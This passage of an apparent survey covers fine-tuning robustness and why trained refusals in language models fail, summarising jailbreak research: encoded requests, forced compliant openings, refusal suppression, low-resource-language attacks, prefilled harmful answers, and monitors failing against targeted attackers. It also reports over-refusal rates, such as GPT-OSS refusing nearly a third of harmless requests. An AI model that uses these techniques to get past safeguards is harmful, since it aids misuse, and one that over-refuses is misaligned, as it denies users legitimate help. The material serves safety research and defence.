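A matching term compares each caption with all the images in the batch. The loss is low when an image is much closer to its own caption than to the other captions.

The researchers compared several methods on the same CLIP model, smaller than the one in the table above. In the last two columns they also averaged the weights as in WiSE-FT, choosing α by accuracy on familiar data. All figures are percentages:

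| Method | ImageNet | Five shifts | ImageNet, averaged weights | Five shifts, averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 68.3 | 58.7 | – | – |
| Linear probing | 79.9 | 57.2 | 80.0 | 58.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.4 | 54.8 | 82.5 | 61.3 |
| LP-FT | 81.8 | 60.5 | 82.1 | 61.8 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 60.2 | 82.9 | 63.2 |

Under shift, FLYP scored 5.4 points higher than full fine-tuning and about the same as LP-FT. Averaging the weights improved full fine-tuning by 6.5 points, more than switching to FLYP did. With averaging applied to both, FLYP's lead over full fine-tuning fell to 1.9 points. Changing the objective therefore helps less when the weights are already averaged, although combining the two gave the best result.

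Weight averaging was less reliable outside ImageNet. On wildlife photographs from unfamiliar cameras, it did not improve on full fine-tuning when Goyal and colleagues chose the α with the best accuracy on familiar data. Wortsman and colleagues gained 6.2 points on the same benchmark with α fixed at 0.5. The two teams used different versions of CLIP, which may explain the difference, but accuracy on familiar data may also be a poor guide to the best α.

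Nobody has fully explained why FLYP helps. Using an ordinary classification loss, while still training both networks and using the captions as the head, lowered accuracy on the wildlife photographs by 2 points on familiar cameras and 0.6 on unfamiliar ones. Freezing the text network lowered accuracy by 2.5 and 1.3 points. FLYP's objective counts another picture's caption as wrong even if both pictures show the same class, but correcting this apparent flaw lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on a dataset of tumor images. The FLYP paper concludes that matching the pretraining procedure exactly is what matters, but this describes the pattern without giving a mechanism. FLYP also requires developers to train a second network and know how the model was originally trained, and small batches slightly reduced its accuracy under shift on ImageNet.

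### When language models stop reading the context

Supervised fine-tuning of a language model already resembles FLYP, since it keeps both the next-token prediction objective and the output layer from pretraining. If random heads and new objectives were the only causes of lost robustness, this kind of fine-tuning would not make language models less robust.

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, found a different kind of loss. People often make up for a model's outdated knowledge by putting newer information into the prompt, such as an article that names Lionel Messi's current team. This works only if the model relies on the article over what it learned in training. Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of instructions and good responses, should teach models to do this.

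The researchers measured how often a model answered from its prompt when the prompt contradicted what the model had learned. They altered the biographies of 500 real people, wrote 400 questions about fictional world events, and instructed the models to end famous sayings with the wrong word. They tracked this in three models from 2023, Llama 2, Mistral and Pythia, each with about 7 billion parameters, while fine-tuning them on three public instruction datasets.

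Reliance on the prompt first rose and then fell during fine-tuning. For Llama 2, it rose from about 30% to 60% and then fell to around 35%, even as scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. The peak came well before the end of the first pass through the training data, so ordinary overfitting does not explain the decline.

The decline was also not explained by the model memorizing new facts that contradicted the test prompts, since reliance on invented capital cities still declined after the researchers removed all examples that mentioned countries or capitals. A shortage of examples with a context did not explain it either. About 30% of the examples in one dataset, Alpaca, had a context, and training on those alone produced the same decline.

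The drop in context reliance did depend on whether the training examples required their context. A model has to read the passage to learn which instrument Emmy plays, but it may know from pretraining that Einstein played the violin. When Goyal and colleagues removed the quarter of the data whose answers were easiest to predict without the context, reliance barely fell during fine-tuning.

The researchers explain this by the order in which the errors shrink. At first the model does badly on examples like Emmy's, so these dominate the gradient and the model learns to use the passage. After that, most of the gradient comes from examples like Einstein's, where drawing on memory lowers the loss further. For a one-layer network under simplifying assumptions, the researchers proved that the first training step shifts attention toward the context and the second shifts it back. In Llama 2, average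 attention to the context also rose and then fell, though they do not claim that this caused the change in its answers.

The remedies had limited success. Removing examples that don't need their context lowers benchmark scores, and it is hard to do with the many datasets that don't mark which part of a prompt is context. Adding a set of question-answer pairs with deliberately false contexts, a tenth the size of Alpaca, made the model follow the altered biographies more often but not the altered sayings. It also lowered accuracy on SQuAD, an ordinary reading test, from 76% to 62%. If safety examples behave the same way, adding examples of one new kind of request may do little for other kinds. Updating only the weights that direct attention helped with the fictional events but not with biographies or sayings, and it could also lower benchmark scores.

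*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that context-dependent examples are rare in three instruction datasets. When these examples were marked with a special token during training, models paid more attention to the context whenever the token appeared in a prompt. The method requires few extra resources, but someone has to decide when to add the token to a prompt.

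Later work shows that the effect depends heavily on how the conflicting information is presented. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned models from three families. The tuned models followed a false fact much less often than the base models when the prompt merely swapped it in, but both kinds of model followed it 88% to 100% of the time when a coherent passage supported it.

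Following the context may not always be the right goal, since a model that rejects a false statement given without support may be behaving sensibly. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen3 models with more context made them more accurate when the context supported the correct answer, but generally less accurate when it was missing or misleading. The result held across several model sizes and for questions about health, law, economics and psychology. Training a model to accept new facts from a document may therefore also make it easier to mislead with an inaccurate one.

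### Longer pretraining can make fine-tuning more damaging

More pretraining nearly always improves a model before fine-tuning, but it may also make the model more fragile. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining. They fine-tuned each copy on the same instruction data, using the learning rate that worked best for that copy.

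After fine-tuning, the copy of OLMo-1B pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on standard reasoning and question-answering tests. It performed about as well as a copy with half as much pretraining. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining, though the losses they measured were modest.

They looked for the cause in much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, which they pretrained themselves on 4 to 128 billion tokens. This removed a weakness of the OLMo comparison, where the copies came from different points in a single training run and so also differed in their final pretraining learning rate. When the researchers added the same amount of random noise to the weights, models with longer pretraining got worse by a larger amount. The same happened when they fine-tuned the models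 at a fixed learning rate. At first, longer pretraining improves the model faster than it increases this sensitivity, but eventually the added sensitivity outweighs the improvement.

In a simple linear network, Springer and colleagues could calculate the turning point. Such a network learns features one at a time in order of their strength, σ₁ > σ₂ > …. Learning feature *n* reduces the pretraining loss by σₙ². But it also gives noise another direction in which to do harm. If the noise has variance γ² and the data have *d* dimensions, the loss after adding noise changes by at least

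$$2d\gamma^2\sigma_n - \sigma_n^2 = (2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n.$$

This is positive once σₙ falls below 2*d*γ². After that, each additional feature makes the perturbed model worse, and with larger perturbations this decline starts after fewer features.

It is unclear how much this matters for large models. The effect did not appear in OLMo-7B pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. At 3 trillion tokens, OLMo-1B had seen roughly 3,000 tokens per parameter and OLMo-7B only about 430. The figure is about 1,900 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and less than 200 for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. If the effect depends on this ratio, which the study does not establish, small models with very long pretraining are the most at risk.

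Developers can reduce the damage from fine-tuning with a lower learning rate or a penalty for moving the weights far from their pretrained values, but both can leave the model worse at the new task. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) points out that low learning rates also require many more training steps. It recommends replay, which mixes pretraining data or text the model generated into the fine-tuning data. Replay greatly reduced forgetting even at high learning rates. Penalizing changes in the model's predictions on the replayed text worked better than training the model to predict that text again. Replay requires extra computation, and people who fine-tune someone else's model often have no access to its pretraining data, so self-generated text is the more practical option for them.

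### Does reinforcement learning preserve more?

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, making the better-scoring ones more likely. The best evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that this disturbs the model's other abilities less than supervised fine-tuning on answers from another source.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. Because a model can forget little simply by learning little, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between learning and forgetting. They measured forgetting on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and programming,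 and for the robot on opening and closing drawers. With reinforcement learning, these scores barely changed as the model improved at its new task. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance on the new task only with substantial forgetting, and the difference was greatest for mathematics.

The two objectives show where the difference might come from. With π for the model and *y* for an answer to prompt *x*, they are

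$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{data}}}[\log \pi(y\mid x)], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[A(x,y)\log\pi(y\mid x)].$$

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on answers from a dataset, whereas reinforcement learning trains it on answers sampled from the current model, weighting each by how much better it scored than other answers to the same prompt. With reinforcement learning, the model can therefore learn only from answers it already has some chance of giving, and it tends to end up close to where it started.

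Shenfeld and colleagues found that they could predict forgetting from how far the model's answers on the new task had moved:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big].$$

Here π₀ is the original model, and the KL divergence measures how differently two models spread probability over the possible answers, with zero meaning no difference. In the language model experiments, a curve based on this quantity explained 71% of the variance in forgetting. The divergence is a practical warning sign because developers can compute it without data from the older tasks.

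The researchers ran a stronger test on a toy task, training a small network to decide whether a handwritten digit is even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. If a picture of a 4 is labeled "2", the label is correct, but supervised fine-tuning on it moves the network away from "4", the answer it would naturally give. Reinforcement learning rewards both answers equally. In this setting the divergence explained 96% of the variance in forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose the correct labels that required the least change. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore comes from the answers the model learns from, not from the training algorithm itself.

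A rival explanation for why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting is that it discourages wrong answers, which supervised fine-tuning never shows the model. Shenfeld and colleagues tested a variant that reinforced successful attempts without penalizing failures. It also stayed close to the original model, so training on the model's own answers seems to matter more. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise found more forgetting with supervised fine-tuning across several tasks and models, and also attributes reinforcement learning's advantage to training on the model's own answers. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves for a simple classifier that supervised fine-tuning can cause forgetting even when every example is correct, because the classifier also learns the examples' arbitrary preferences among equally good answers.

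Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute because the model has to generate many answers throughout training, and it also requires a reliable way to score them. Some of this work can be avoided. Shenfeld and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train a second model on the answers of a model trained with reinforcement learning, and the second model learned and forgot roughly as much as the first. But staying close to the original model also limits what a model can learn through reinforcement learning. According to *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), earlier studies found that models trained this way rarely solve problems that the original model could not solve even in many attempts.

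These experiments measured whether models kept abilities unrelated to the new task. A model could keep all its knowledge of chemistry and programming and still apply a newly learned rule only to prompts like those it was trained on. LP-FT, WiSE-FT and FLYP preserve accuracy on unfamiliar versions of the same task, which is closer to what a safeguard needs when someone rewords a harmful request.

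## Why do trained refusals fail on unfamiliar kinds of request?

Refusal training fails on some requests because they differ from its examples, and on others because it conflicts with the rest of the model's training. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls the first cause mismatched generalization and the second competing objectives. Only the first is a distribution shift, so the second limits how many safeguard failures Raghunathan's thesis can explain.

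### Narrow data and conflicting goals

A model may have learned from the web to read a rare language or an encoded message without being trained on examples of refusing harmful requests in that form. It may then respond to such a request as it would to any other, a failure called mismatched generalization.

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, both from spring 2023, on 32 harmful requests drawn from the developers' own safety tests. When the requests were in plain English, GPT-4 complied with one and Claude with none. When the requests and answers were in an encoding that replaces text with strings of letters and digits, GPT-4 complied with 11 and Claude with 12. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, complied with only one encoded request, mostly because it could not read the encoding. The ability to read the encoding made the stronger models vulnerable, and Wei and colleagues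 expect larger models to keep gaining abilities that their safety training does not cover.

Competing objectives arise because developers train one model to do several things at once. The method behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, on which GPT-4's training built, maximizes roughly

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_0)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{pretraining}}[\log\pi(z)].$$

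The reward *r* reflects human preferences, including a preference for refusing harmful requests. The second term penalizes departures from the original model π₀, and the third rewards predicting ordinary text. A refusal that follows a cheerful promise to help may score well on the first term but poorly on the other two, because people rarely write that way. Wei and colleagues argue that neither more data nor a larger model will remove this conflict.

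In two comparisons on GPT-4, the instructions in a prompt affected how often refusals failed. Prompts that told the model to begin its answer with a compliant phrase succeeded for 22% of the requests, against 6% when the phrase was neutral. Prompts that ruled out the usual wording of refusals succeeded for 25%, but for none when the researchers reversed the rules. Distance from the training data cannot explain these differences, because the two prompts in each pair are about equally unlike ordinary safety examples. However, the numbers are small, with 22% representing only seven requests, and dictating the opening never worked on Claude v1.3.

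The two causes also overlap. When only the request was encoded, GPT-4 complied with 9% of requests and Claude with none. Much of the encoding's effect therefore came from the form of the answer, not just from the unfamiliar input.

Claude v1.3 refused every harmful request framed as role play, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to. It even refused a harmless request in the same format. That training did not protect it against other kinds of jailbreak, as one would expect if trained refusals work only on requests similar to the training examples.

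### Language as a test case

Translating a harmful request changes the input but not the correct response, so it is a covariate shift. The shift is also natural, since most people who write in Slovenian are not trying to evade a safeguard. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, reports that safety training in languages with plenty of data often carries over poorly to languages with little.

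Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, measured how much carries over. They generated harmful requests in 12 European languages and paired each with a refusal and a harmful answer. The resulting dataset, RefusEU, has 2,889 training pairs and 1,400 test requests per language. They started from versions of Llama 3.1 whose refusals other people had disabled, so that Meta's own safety training would not blur the comparison. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The average attack success rates, in percent, were:

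| Training data | Pairs | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 67.2 | 68.7 | 59.8 | 59.0 |
| English | 2,889 | 1.2 | 9.1 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 0.6 | 5.2 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 6.0 |

The high-resource languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The paper counts Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian as low-resource.

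Training only in English prevented most failures in every language, but the 70-billion-parameter model still complied with 19.8% of harmful requests in Slovenian, against 0.05% in English. Training on all 12 languages cut the Slovenian figure to 1.5%. Some of this gain may come from having twelve times as many training pairs. But training on the six high-resource languages, with six times as many pairs as English alone, still left an average compliance rate of 5.2% in the low-resource languages, so examples in those languages evidently mattered. Similarly, CLIP recognized sketches mostly because it had trained on sketches.

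Krasnodębska and colleagues' averages show that the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model did better with English data alone (2.5% over all languages) than with the 12-language data (3.5%), although they write that the 12-language data worked best for both sizes. After English-only training, however, this model often stopped answering in the user's language. The share of answers in the right language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The model may have switched to English to refuse, in which case the low rates are weak evidence that it learned to refuse in Slovak.

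The researchers also trained the smaller model on one language at a time, using the same amount of data for each. Refusals transferred well between related languages. The attack success rate was 1.9% in Portuguese after training on Spanish, and 2.1% in Spanish after training on Portuguese. Training on English worked even better, reducing the rate to about 0.4% in each. Between distant languages, transfer depended on the direction. The rate was 6.2% in Latvian after training on English, but 35% in English after training on Latvian. These two figures should be similar if only the difference between the languages mattered. A model may need a good command of a language before it can learn a general rule from examples in it. The test requests cover the same categories of harm as the training data, so these tests isolate the effect of language but do not show how a model would handle a new kind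 of harm in a new language.

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested newer models with their developers' safety training intact. They turned 200 harmful English requests from the HarmBench benchmark into templates, translated these into 59 other languages, and filled the gaps with harmful terms. Filling the gaps with harmless terms gave a test of over-refusal. The rates below are percentages:

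| Model | Attack success, original English | Attack success, translated | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 4.6 |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 5.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 31.8 |

Olmo's results fit mismatched generalization, but Llama's show the opposite pattern. The translated requests contain different harmful terms from the originals, so language may not be the only reason for either gap. Still, Llama complied with 13% of direct requests in English, the language with the most safety data, which is some evidence that distribution shift is not the only cause. Meta may also classify requests as harmful or harmless differently from the benchmark. GPT-OSS achieved its low rates partly by refusing almost a third of the requests labeled harmless. Human raters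 agreed with only 65% of those labels, so the true share of harmless requests refused is probably lower.

Neuwinger and colleagues then fine-tuned several smaller models on a similar dataset in 44 languages. Attack success fell almost as much in languages outside the dataset as in those it included. For Olmo 3 7B, attack success on HarmBench fell from 21.5% to 2.9%, but over-refusal rose from 2.7% to 19.8%, so part of the improvement came from refusing more requests of all kinds. For Apertus 8B, both rates fell.

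The largest gaps are in languages that most benchmarks leave out. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) found that the 2024 model Qwen2.5-14B failed to refuse 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. A failure to refuse does not always produce dangerous help, and the attack success rate in Belarusian was only about 16%. Qwen3.5's average of 0.4% across 59 languages suggests that newer models do much better, though a few of those languages could still have much higher rates.

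Ivanova also measured how well the model's activations separated harmful requests from harmless ones, using a score where 1 means clearly distinct groups and 0 means heavy overlap. The score was 0.356 in English, 0.169 in Belarusian and below 0.09 in the other three languages. The model seems not to have detected the harm in these requests, or perhaps failed to process their meaning.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found something similar in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They subtracted the average activations for harmless English prompts from those for harmful ones. The difference, *r*<sub>en</sub>, is a direction associated with refusal. They computed the same difference, *r*<sub>ℓ</sub>, for another language and asked how much of the English signal it retained:

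$$\text{retained}=100\cdot\frac{r_{\text{en}}\cdot r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}}\cdot r_{\text{en}}}.$$

For Twi, Hausa and Amharic, the result was below 9% in all three models in the study's table, and sometimes negative. Swahili reached 27% in Llama but was negative in the other two. The study examined activations instead of answers, so it does not show how often these models would have complied. All of these language results come from open models, and the strongest closed models may have smaller gaps.

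### The first few tokens

Refusal training may change little inside a model beyond how its answers begin. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call this shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They gave 330 harmful instructions to pretrained models without safety training. Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them and Gemma-7B to 85.4%. When the researchers began each answer with the opening words of an apologetic refusal, these rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. The models could already continue a refusal, so safety training could achieve most of its effect just by teaching them to start one.

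The safety-trained versions of both models showed signs of this shortcut. Their next-token probabilities differed from those of the original models mainly at the first few tokens of a harmful answer. When the researchers supplied the beginning of such an answer for the models to continue, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50%.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why training concentrates there. Let *p* be the vector of probabilities that the model gives each possible next token, *p*<sub>y</sub> the probability of the correct one, and *e*<sub>y</sub> a vector with 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere. In supervised fine-tuning, the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's output scores *z* is

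$$\nabla_z(-\log p_y)=p-e_y,\qquad \lVert p-e_y\rVert\le\sqrt{2}\,(1-p_y).$$

If the model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 1%, the gradient there has a length of about 1. If it gives a later word 99%, the length is at most 0.014, so training on that word barely changes the model. Lyu and colleagues prove a similar result for DPO. But in the Llama models they measured, later words of a refusal had probabilities nearer 50%, so these words still contribute to training and the effect is weaker than expected from the theorem.

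Reinforcement learning can strengthen the shortcut. Qi and colleagues point out that if a model always opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful beginning during training, so it is rarely penalized for continuing one.

How far into an answer safety training changes the model's behavior depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 of an answer. The average was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with a staged version. Shallow alignment is therefore a tendency of common training methods, though the evidence for it comes from selected models and settings (*EvalSafetyGap*, 2026).

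### Which task does the model infer?

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed that fine-tuning mainly changes which task a model infers from a prompt, leaving its underlying abilities intact. One can write a model as a mixture over tasks *t*:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_t p(t\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,t).$$

Suppose a model infers from each prompt whether its task is to answer or to refuse. Refusal training makes the model more likely to infer "refuse" for prompts like the training examples, but may barely change that probability for other prompts. If the probability is 99% for a request in English and 10% for the same request in Tajik, the model complies 1% of the time in English and 90% of the time in Tajik, even though its knowledge of the subject is the same in both cases.

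The evidence that abilities survive fine-tuning comes mostly from small models. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) found that fine-tuning rarely altered what its models could do. Fine-tuning usually added a thin "wrapper" that hid an ability, and a few more training steps could bring the ability back.

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) studied refusal in an artificial language. Each input combined an operation with the symbols to apply it to, and the combination determined whether the input counted as unsafe, just as a request to design something is harmless for a bicycle but not for a bomb. Safety fine-tuning made small weight changes that cancelled the activations of unsafe inputs and left those of safe inputs mostly alone. To imitate mismatched generalization, the researchers added operations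 that did the same thing as familiar ones but never appeared in the safety data. The activations for these inputs resembled those for safe inputs, so the weight changes had little effect on them. Similar experiments on Llama 2 and Llama 3 supported the main findings.

Inputs that imitated competing objectives also produced activations like those of safe inputs. So when a model processes a harmful request as if it were safe, either of the two causes could be responsible.

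### Several policies in one model

A third possibility is that a model contains several conditional policies, each a complete rule for how to behave on different kinds of input, and that training only changes which one it follows. In Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, the model is

$$\pi_w(y\mid x)=\sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(y\mid x),\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}.$$

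Let *r*<sub>i</sub> be the average reward of policy *i* on the training tasks and *r̄* the average reward of the whole mixture. If reinforcement learning can adjust only the weights, then

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt}=w_i\,(r_i-\bar r).$$

In the long run, training leaves only the policies that earn the highest reward. If several tie, the one that was most likely at the start increases its lead over the others. The rules "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harmful requests in English" earn exactly the same reward on English data, so training on that data strengthens whichever rule was already more likely.

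To demonstrate this, Barzdukas and colleagues trained Gemma 3 1B to imitate two characters on multiple-choice questions, each labeled A or B. "Alice" answered questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, and "Bob" did the opposite. The model behaved like each character about half the time. After reinforcement learning on questions labeled A, its accuracy on those rose from 40% to 63%, while its accuracy on questions labeled B fell from 40% to zero. The questions were identical apart from the label, so the model had not lost the ability to answer those labeled B. Versions of the experiment with other models, including Gemma 3 27B, gave the same pattern.

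In another experiment, the labels were years. The researchers trained a model on questions labeled 2025 and then on questions labeled 2026. It improved on each year in turn but still refused every question labeled 2027. Retraining on recent data would not help such a model with future data.

The researchers deliberately put these policies into the models, and they present the results only as proof that such failures are possible. No one knows whether ordinary safety training produces anything similar.

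### Where the predictions differ

The formulas for task inference and conditional policies are almost the same, except that the weights depend on the prompt only in task inference. If refusal training changes task inference, new safety examples should help most with similar requests and do little for distant ones. If refusal training selects among conditional policies, new examples can change behavior on any kind of request, however different, and can make it worse. Under shallow alignment, familiarity matters less. Even a plain English request can succeed once the answer has begun without a refusal, and training on more varied requests will not help unless it also changes what happens later in the answer.

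The European results do not settle which of these two accounts is right. English examples protected Spanish and Portuguese better than those two languages protected each other, whereas related languages should have helped each other most if similarity mattered most. Training did not raise the attack success rate above its starting value in any of the 144 combinations of training and test language, although the conditional-policy account allows for such harm. The result is still consistent with that account if, for example, Llama already contained a policy of refusing in every language. The account is therefore hard to refute without knowing in advance which policies a model contains.

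The shallow alignment and task inference explanations also differ on whether the model detects the harm. Models often seem not to detect it in Tajik and Twi, as task inference would predict. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found the opposite in models that were already writing a harmful answer. When a marker that normally opens the assistant's turn was inserted into the answer, the activations at that marker distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones, and did so more clearly in longer answers. These models kept writing even though they had the information needed to stop, which fits shallow alignment better. The two kinds of failure probably have different mechanisms, so training on examples in more languages may fix the failures in Tajik and Twi without making models stop partway through a harmful answer.

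Researchers could help separate the two accounts by giving the model a harmful request in Tajik and supplying the first few words of a refusal. If the model completed the refusal, as the untrained models did in Qi and colleagues' experiment, it lacked only the right opening. If it went back to answering the request, teaching it to begin with a refusal in Tajik would not be enough.

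## Is an attacker just another source of distribution shift?

An attacker does cause a distribution shift, but the shift depends on the model. Slovenian speakers keep writing in Slovenian however well a model handles it, whereas an attacker looks for whatever the model handles badly and looks again after developers fix it. High average accuracy, even on shifted data, is therefore weak evidence of security. But attackers have limited time and money, so a safeguard that fails in the worst case can still be worth having.

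### Average loss and worst-case loss

The worst-case loss against an attacker is the highest expected loss *R*<sub>Q</sub>(*f*) over the whole set 𝒜 of distributions *Q* that the attacker could produce:

$$R_{\text{worst}}(f)=\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{A}}R_Q(f).$$

If the attacker can send the same input every time, the worst distribution consists entirely of the input with the highest loss, because an average can't exceed its largest term. It no longer matters how rare that input is in ordinary use.

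Suppose a filter catches 99% of harmful requests in common formats but only 40% in a rare one, and 99% of the harmful requests in the test set use common formats. The filter's overall detection rate is

$$0.99\times0.99+0.01\times0.40=0.9841,$$

or about 98.4%. An attacker who uses only the rare format gets through 60% of the time. With three independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If the filter always blocks the same requests, repeating one gains nothing and the figure stays at 60%.

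Developers who rely on the overall rate may also choose the wrong improvement. If they caught 99.9% of requests in common formats, the overall rate would rise to 99.3%, but this attacker would be unaffected. Catching 90% in the rare format would cut the attacker's chance of success on a single try from 60% to 10%, even though the overall rate would rise only to 98.9%.

*Reflections and Fragments* (2026), which studies attacks spread over several messages, proves that a monitor can have an arbitrarily small average error rate under a fixed distribution and still fail every time against one particular attacker. The error rate stays small because the attacker's harmful sequence of messages is rare in the data used to measure it. The proof constructs such a case, so it shows that the gap is possible, not that it is common.

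Some researchers nevertheless treat attacks and natural shifts as a single problem. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, survey methods that look for the decision with the best result under the worst distribution in an "ambiguity set". Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, applied this idea to neural networks. In simplified form, they chose the model's weights θ to solve

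$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{Q:\,W(P,Q)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)],$$

where *W* measures how far one would have to move the training data to turn *P* into *Q*, and ρ is the furthest that the attacker may move it. For smooth loss functions, they could guarantee a moderate level of robustness at little extra cost.

The set is hard to choose. A small ρ covers imperceptible changes to an image but may not cover a harmful request translated into another language, which can be far from the original. A large ρ trains the model for shifts that may never happen. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) found that worst-case training reduced average performance somewhat but lowered losses on difficult groups of inputs. It also notes that such training need not help with shifts other than the worst case.

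### Evidence from image classifiers

Early work on image classifiers suggests that robustness to attacks and robustness to natural shifts are different properties, because training for one rarely improved the other. The usual defense against attacks was adversarial training, in which developers alter training images to cause errors and then teach the model to classify them correctly. In a 2020 comparison, Taori and colleagues found that a classifier's resistance to small adversarial changes barely predicted its effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

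Another exception, besides the video frames mentioned earlier, was a model that combined adversarial training with a change in architecture. It had an effective robustness of 22.7 points on ImageNet-R, the test set of art and other renditions. Its accuracy there was 5.7 points higher than the corresponding ordinary model's, so this gain was useful in practice.

Adversarial training can also make a model rely more on misleading cues. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, distinguish core features, which determine the correct answer, from spurious ones, which merely tend to accompany it. In a photograph of a duck, the bird is a core feature and the water a spurious one. Take a linear model with weights θ and an attacker who can add any change δ of size at most ε to the input. The largest squared error the attacker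 can cause is

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\big(y-\theta\cdot(x+\delta)\big)^2=\big(|y-\theta\cdot x|+\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_*\big)^2,$$

where ‖θ‖<sub>*</sub> is a measure of the size of the weights that depends on how one measures δ. Adversarial training therefore favors small weights, and a model can often reduce this measure by spreading its weights over more features.

Suppose a core feature *c* and a spurious feature *s* are always equal in the training data, and the correct output is *c*. A model that uses only *c* has a weight vector of length 1. A model that computes 0.5*c* + 0.5*s* is equally accurate in training, but its weight vector has a length of about 0.71. If the Euclidean length of δ is limited, an attacker can change the second model's output by 29% less than the first's. But when *s* is 0 in new data, the second model outputs only half the correct value.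 If the limit instead applies to each feature separately, spreading the weights doesn't help unless the spurious feature varies on a larger scale than the core one.

Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained classifiers on pictures of objects pasted onto new backgrounds. An ordinary ResNet-50 was 9.7% less accurate with random backgrounds than with backgrounds from the object's own class, and one adversarially trained version was 18.9% less accurate. The gap was larger than for ordinary classifiers in nine of the ten models trained against attacks limited in overall size (ℓ2), but in only five of the ten trained against attacks limited in how much they change each pixel (ℓ∞). Noise and blur, which affect objects and backgrounds alike, lowered accuracy in proportion for both ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers. Adversarial training therefore seems to reduce robustness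 to natural shifts that break a spurious correlation, but not to all natural shifts.

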